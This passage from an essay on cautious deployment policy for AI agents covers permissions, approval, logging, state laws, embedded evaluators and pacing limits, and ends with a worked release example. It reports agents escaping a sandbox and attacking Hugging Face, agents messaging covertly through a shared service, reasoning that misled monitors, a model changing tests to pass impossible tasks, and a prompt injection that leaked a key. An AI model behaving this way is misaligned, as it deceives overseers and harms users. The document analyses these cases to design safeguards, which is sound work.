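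The timing doesn't fit the August pause, which OpenAI announced before Astra was available. It fits the September discussions better, although a serious escape followed within days and gave OpenAI a good safety reason to stop. A pause can reduce danger whatever the company's motives. The motive matters more for how long the pause lasts, because a lab that paused for lack of chips would want to restart when new ones arrived, whether or not its safeguards were ready.

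The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records a related complaint about the employees' July statement, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. Labs then paused some of that work, which partly answers the complaint. The pauses show that labs can stop specific kinds of training for weeks and stay competitive, so a lab can't credibly claim that competition rules out every delay. No lab has tried stopping for a year, so we don't know whether one could.

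## What a cautious deployment policy would contain

A pause is a blunt measure, and most of the time a lab isn't pausing. It still has to decide which jobs to give an agent, what the agent can access and when to withdraw it. With a deployment policy, the lab makes those decisions before a deadline or an eager customer can influence them.

OpenAI published an early attempt at such a policy as a white paper in December 2023, when GPT-4 could do only a limited range of real tasks. Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: checking that an agent suits the task, restricting its actions, setting cautious defaults, keeping its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, tracing it to somebody accountable and being able to interrupt it. They called these building blocks and listed questions to answer before turning them into rules. Most later guidance elaborates on the same list. But the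 paper's examples are assistants that serve a customer, whereas the worst incidents of 2026 happened in labs' own tests.

### Whether the task needs an agent

Suppose a company wants to sort 5,000 support emails a day into twelve categories. An ordinary program can send each email to a model and accept only one of the twelve labels in reply. Someone who hides instructions in an email can then, at worst, cause a wrong label. An agent with access to the mailbox could sort the emails too, but it could also forward or delete them. The company gains nothing from those extra abilities, so it should use the program.

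This check takes little effort, but people forget to repeat it. A month later somebody asks whether the program could answer the easy emails too, and then issue small refunds, and soon the company has an agent that nobody decided to build. A policy should therefore require the company to repeat the check whenever a system gets a new tool.

Refusing too often also does harm. Pattison and colleagues point out that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. They argue that websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. That is a good rule for labs too. If an agent might spend too much, for example, a spending limit is better than withholding the agent.

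### Autonomy that depends on the action

One agent may edit a test file and delete a customer's records within the same minute, so a single autonomy level for the whole agent is too crude. It makes more sense to set the level by how much a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it:

| | A mistake costs little | A mistake costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | The agent acts alone, and people check a sample | The agent works on a copy, and a person approves the result |
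| Hard to undo | The agent acts alone up to a fixed limit, such as $50 a day | A person approves each action or carries it out |

A low error rate isn't enough to move an action out of the last box. If an agent makes 10,000 small edits, gets 1% wrong and each mistake costs $5 to fix, the damage is $500. If it makes 100 changes to live databases with an error rate of only 0.01%, and each error costs $2 million, the expected damage is

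100 × 0.0001 × $2,000,000 = $20,000

Actions are hard to sort into these levels. A command that runs a script can do whatever the script does, and the agent may have written the script. A list of approved command names is therefore easy to get round, so engineers need to enforce the levels by limiting what the agent's account can reach. The table also doesn't cover the danger that Mitchell and colleagues stressed, that several individually harmless actions can do damage together.

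### Permissions and isolation

In October 2025, Meta published a simple test for permissions, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it can read material that an attacker could have written, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If a job needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

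The shop's bug-fixing agent would break the rule if it read customers' order notes, held the payment key and could edit the live program. The shop could comply by giving the agent a copy of the code to edit and withholding the payment key.

The rule is easy to remember and apply, which matters a lot in a company with hundreds of agents. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. If it reads hostile web pages and can change files, an attacker may get it to delete a project even though it has no secrets to leak. The rule also addresses only prompt injection, so it doesn't cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where nobody outside OpenAI had planted instructions in the agents.

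Those agents were supposed to have no internet access, so engineers filling in a form about the three properties would have recorded the wrong answer. A cautious policy would require staff to test the isolation before each large run and again after anyone changes the shared services. For coding agents, which already do well in sandboxes, the main burden is engineers' time. The burden is greater for research agents that need current information.

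The user's permission may not be enough either. According to Pattison and colleagues, a standard forming in a legal dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity would require authorisation from both the user and the website.

### Approval that people still read

Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and they got worse as they handled more requests. So the policy should limit approval requests, perhaps to ten a day for each person, and let software handle the rest. Each request should explain in plain language what will change and whether anyone can undo it.

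Singapore's government published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations decide in advance which steps need a person's approval, such as irreversible ones, and check over time that this oversight still works.

One way to check whether reviewers read the requests they approve is to insert an occasional fake that a careful person would reject. If a reviewer rejects 18 out of 20 fakes, the true rate is probably between 70% and 97%, so measuring one person's attention precisely takes many fakes. Reviewers may also learn to recognise them. Even a rough measurement would be better than assuming that reviewers read every request they approve.

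### Records, limits and a way to give up

The scaffold should write the log, and the agent should not have permission to alter it. The lab should also keep the model's written reasoning and avoid rewarding it for merely looking acceptable, because such rewards could make the reasoning less informative. The records should link each agent to a person or company. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

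Full records create a privacy problem, since a coding agent's log may include a customer's passwords or details of unreleased products. A lab might keep full logs for 90 days and only the records of irreversible actions for longer. The reasoning in these logs can also mislead people. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated while it attacked real systems, so monitoring has to cover actions as well as reasoning.

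Limits on time, tool calls and spending give people regular occasions to look at a long run. Limits on communication matter more as groups grow. In a group of n agents that can all message one another, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 300 can form 44,850. If every message has to pass through an orchestrator, 300 sub-agents need only 300 channels, which software can log and filter. This slows teamwork, and some jobs will need a higher limit. Isolation is the weak point, because agents could communicate through anything that two of them can write to. OpenAI's agents did so through a service for installing software.

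An agent also needs a way to report that it can't finish, and training has to make that worth using. Suppose that apparent success scores 1, giving up scores g and detected cheating scores −c, and that cheating goes undetected with probability d. On an impossible task, training favours giving up when

g > d − (1 − d) × c

If cheating has a 30% chance of going undetected (d = 0.3) and there is no penalty for getting caught, the score for giving up (g) has to be above 0.3 to make giving up better than cheating. But then training also favours giving up on any honest task with less than a 30% chance of success. With a penalty of 1, the expected score from cheating falls to −0.4, so a score of zero for giving up is enough. However, the penalty also rewards cheating that is harder to detect. If d rises to 0.6, the expected score from cheating is 0.2, and a score of zero for giving up is no longer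 enough.

### Staged access, internal use and stopping

OpenAI's *Our principles* commits the company to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax constraints as evidence accumulates. In a deployment policy, that means writing down, before anyone has seen the results, what evidence will justify wider access.

The same stages should apply when the lab's own staff use the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that agents at the company can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. A lab that tests a model thoroughly before selling it, but gives it free run of its own research cluster from the first day, has neglected the riskier of the two uses. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer, and that on 18 November it published a safety framework for a model's whole life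 cycle. These assessments delay research, and they rely on the lab to judge its own work.

A stopping condition should specify what triggers it, who can act on it and what must be true before work resumes. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents passing messages in a test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. With a written rule, they might not have had to make that decision. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a major release (OpenAI, 2025), but the July attack came from a test rather than a release.

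Where the freed resources go also matters. In August, OpenAI confined Astra to a more secure research environment after early signs of critical hacking ability. 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026) reports that computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, and that about 85% of the freed computing went to other models. A narrow stop like this disrupts less of a lab's work than a general pause, so a lab is more likely to use it.

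### What the frameworks cover and what the law requires

The frameworks deal with different parts of the problem. The last column is Dario Amodei's outline for a federal law, from his November essay.

| | Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Meta's rule, 2025 | Singapore's framework, 2026 | Amodei's principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Agents in use | Prompt injection | Organisations that deploy agents | Frontier models, including before release |
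| Limits on access | Restricted actions | Two of three properties per session | Limits on tools and data, set in advance | A government power to block training or deployment |
| People's role | Approve some actions and interrupt | Supervise when all three properties apply | Take responsibility and approve important steps | Evaluate the lab from inside |
| Status | Proposal | Company guidance | Voluntary guidance | Proposal for legislation |

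Singapore's framework and Meta's rule will give the most practical help to a company that uses agents, but neither is designed for deciding whether a lab should start training a more capable model.

State law covers the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first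 state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

The audits may be the most useful of these duties, because they don't depend on the lab noticing a problem. A reporting deadline doesn't help until someone knows there is an incident to report, and OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face break-in to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. The fines are small, since $1 million is about six and a half minutes of revenue at Anthropic's October run rate.

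These laws leave the details of an agent's permissions to the company. More laws may follow, since California legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, endorses both but thinks SB 27 in particular needs improvement. Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

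### Evaluators inside the labs

One weakness of a lab's own policy is that the lab decides whether it has complied. Amodei's first remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops.

An evaluator who works inside a lab can watch a model during training and talk to the people who make decisions about it, while an outside tester usually sees the finished model for a few weeks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators can verify safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this over five years. But there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it,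 and no settled way to pay them.

Six people from METR now work inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its findings, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive material. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the lab they assess.

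Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some lab employees. An auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

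That objection is right that evaluators lack authority, but it is less persuasive about information. An evaluator who can't stop a training run can still tell the public that a lab broke its own rule, as long as the lab can't remove that finding. A law could supply much of the missing authority. Amodei wants one that would require every frontier lab to admit evaluators and let the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk.

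### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, with possible extensions by a qualified agency. The wait is meant to stop a chain in which each model builds its successor before people have understood it. A ban on all AI help would be hard to define because labs have used AI for minor engineering work for years. With a wait, labs could still use older models that people have had time to study for that work.

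The wording leaves it unclear which models are "significantly" more capable, so somebody has to decide, and a lab could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. It also leaves unclear how to treat research that serves both safety and capability. An evaluator inside the lab would be better placed than a distant regulator to judge such cases.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's own 14-day trial hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 85 isn't much help. If six more generations of models lead to a dangerous level of capability, six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. Waits of 90 days would total about a year and a half, provided they don't overlap.

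Lifland, whose group estimated the effect of these waits, supports them and also favours capping the computing power that labs spend on AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes requiring labs to release a model publicly before using it for internal AI research. That would end the private head start, but Mowshowitz fears it would give a lab in a hurry to use a dangerous model a reason to release it.

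### What to measure, and when to slow

OpenAI's November proposal would make labs prove their safeguards at each capability threshold. The Canadian commentator Stephen Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair criticism as long as the thresholds have no numbers. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argued that the least developed parts of OpenAI's June policy framework were the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depended.

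OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each correct one. Lower is better. A value of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

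Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse. He proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that labs would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of written-out reasoning.

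Models could reach a limit in that range quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, models would have taken about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window, which is 0.02 wide. At the new rate, they need less than seven weeks, so labs would have to agree on the milestone well before they approached the window.

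The numbers are also hard to compare between labs. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. A lab that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens would report an average loss of 1.0 per token, while a lab that splits it into 1,400 would report 0.71 and appear much closer to the limit. Labs could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters, but they would also need to test on the same text, and OpenAI tested on its own code.

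Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss:

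| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

Kaplan has three objections to limiting how low a model's loss can go. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. A lab could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

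For agents, these objections nearly rule out using loss alone. Models learn most of their agentic skill through reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would restrict the knowledge in a model's parameters and push labs towards the training that most worries critics of agents. But Pachocki allowed for other measurements. Kaplan wants to track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and to combine these measurements with Amodei's waiting period.

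The two companies also differ on when to slow down, according to AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026). Pachocki ties the limit to a level of capability and a milestone in monitoring. Amodei's waiting period starts with each significantly better model, whatever its level of capability. The two approaches would work together, since a wait slows every step and a threshold can stop the next one. But neither company has published a number at which it would stop. A September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, but they have not yet agreed on one.

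### One release decision from start to finish

Imagine a lab with a new coding agent called Wren, which finds and fixes bugs. Customers want fixes that somebody has tested, so Wren has to run code, and an agent is justified. It doesn't have to install its fixes in live systems, so the lab leaves that tool out. Before testing begins, the lab writes down four stages:

| Stage | What Wren may do | What moves it on | What sends it back |
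|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests | Work on copies of code without internet access | 3,000 tasks without an escape attempt; honest reports on 95% of 300 impossible tasks | Any escape attempt, or too much cheating |
| Staff use | Propose changes to the lab's less sensitive code | 10,000 tasks without serious harm; reviewers reject most planted requests | One serious action that nobody requested |
| 200 customers | Propose changes and download software packages | 100,000 tasks without serious harm | A leaked secret or lost data |
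| General release | The same, with stricter settings available | Separate tests for each new permission | A harm rate above the published limit |

Wren fails the first stage because it changes the tests to make them pass on 41 of the 300 impossible tasks. Engineers find that the scoring for one group of training tasks gave no credit for giving up and rarely detected altered tests. They fix the scoring, retrain the model and write 300 new impossible tasks, because the old ones may have influenced the fix. This time Wren cheats on six, and it completes 3,000 ordinary tasks without trying to leave the sandbox.

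A clean record sets a limit on how bad the true rate is likely to be. If something goes wrong with probability p in each task, the chance of n clean tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when p is about

3 ÷ n

If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate is unlikely to be above 0.1%. The lab should still be prepared for as many as ten serious failures in the next 10,000 tasks, which it can tolerate on code it has backed up. Going straight to a million customer tasks a week could mean 1,000 serious failures a week, so each stage includes only a few times as many tasks as the lab has already tested.

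Wren performs well in staff use, but its reviewers reject only 13 of 20 planted requests. An embedded evaluator notices that the reviewers see about 60 requests a day. The lab cuts this to 12 by letting software handle the routine ones, and the reviewers then reject 18 of the next 20 planted requests.

On the ninth day with customers, Wren downloads a package whose instructions contain a hidden message that leads it to send one customer's access key to an unknown website. This meets the stopping condition, and within an hour the lab turns off downloads for all 200 customers, cancels the key and tells the affected customer what happened. The lab returns Wren to staff use but not to the sealed tests, because the fault lies mainly in the permissions. Wren had all three properties in the Rule of Two as soon as it could download packages, and nobody had noticed. The 13,000 clean tasks had not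 included an attacker, so the calculation did not cover this risk.

The lab now limits downloads to an approved list and keeps keys out of Wren's sessions. One leaked key probably isn't a critical safety incident under state law, but the lab publishes a short account so that competitors can check their own agents. Wren repeats the staff stage with planted attacks, then completes 100,000 customer tasks without serious harm.

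The whole process takes 16 weeks, five of them because of the leak. A competitor could overtake the lab in that time, which is the policy's largest drawback.

At general release, Wren will do about a million tasks a week. A record of 100,000 tasks without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.003%, or 30 failures a week. If a typical failure costs $2,000, those failures would cost $60,000 a week, which the lab accepts. The sales team then asks for permission for Wren to change live databases, where a failure could cost $2 million. Thirty such failures a week could cost $60 million, so the lab releases Wren without that permission and starts a new set of tests for database changes.
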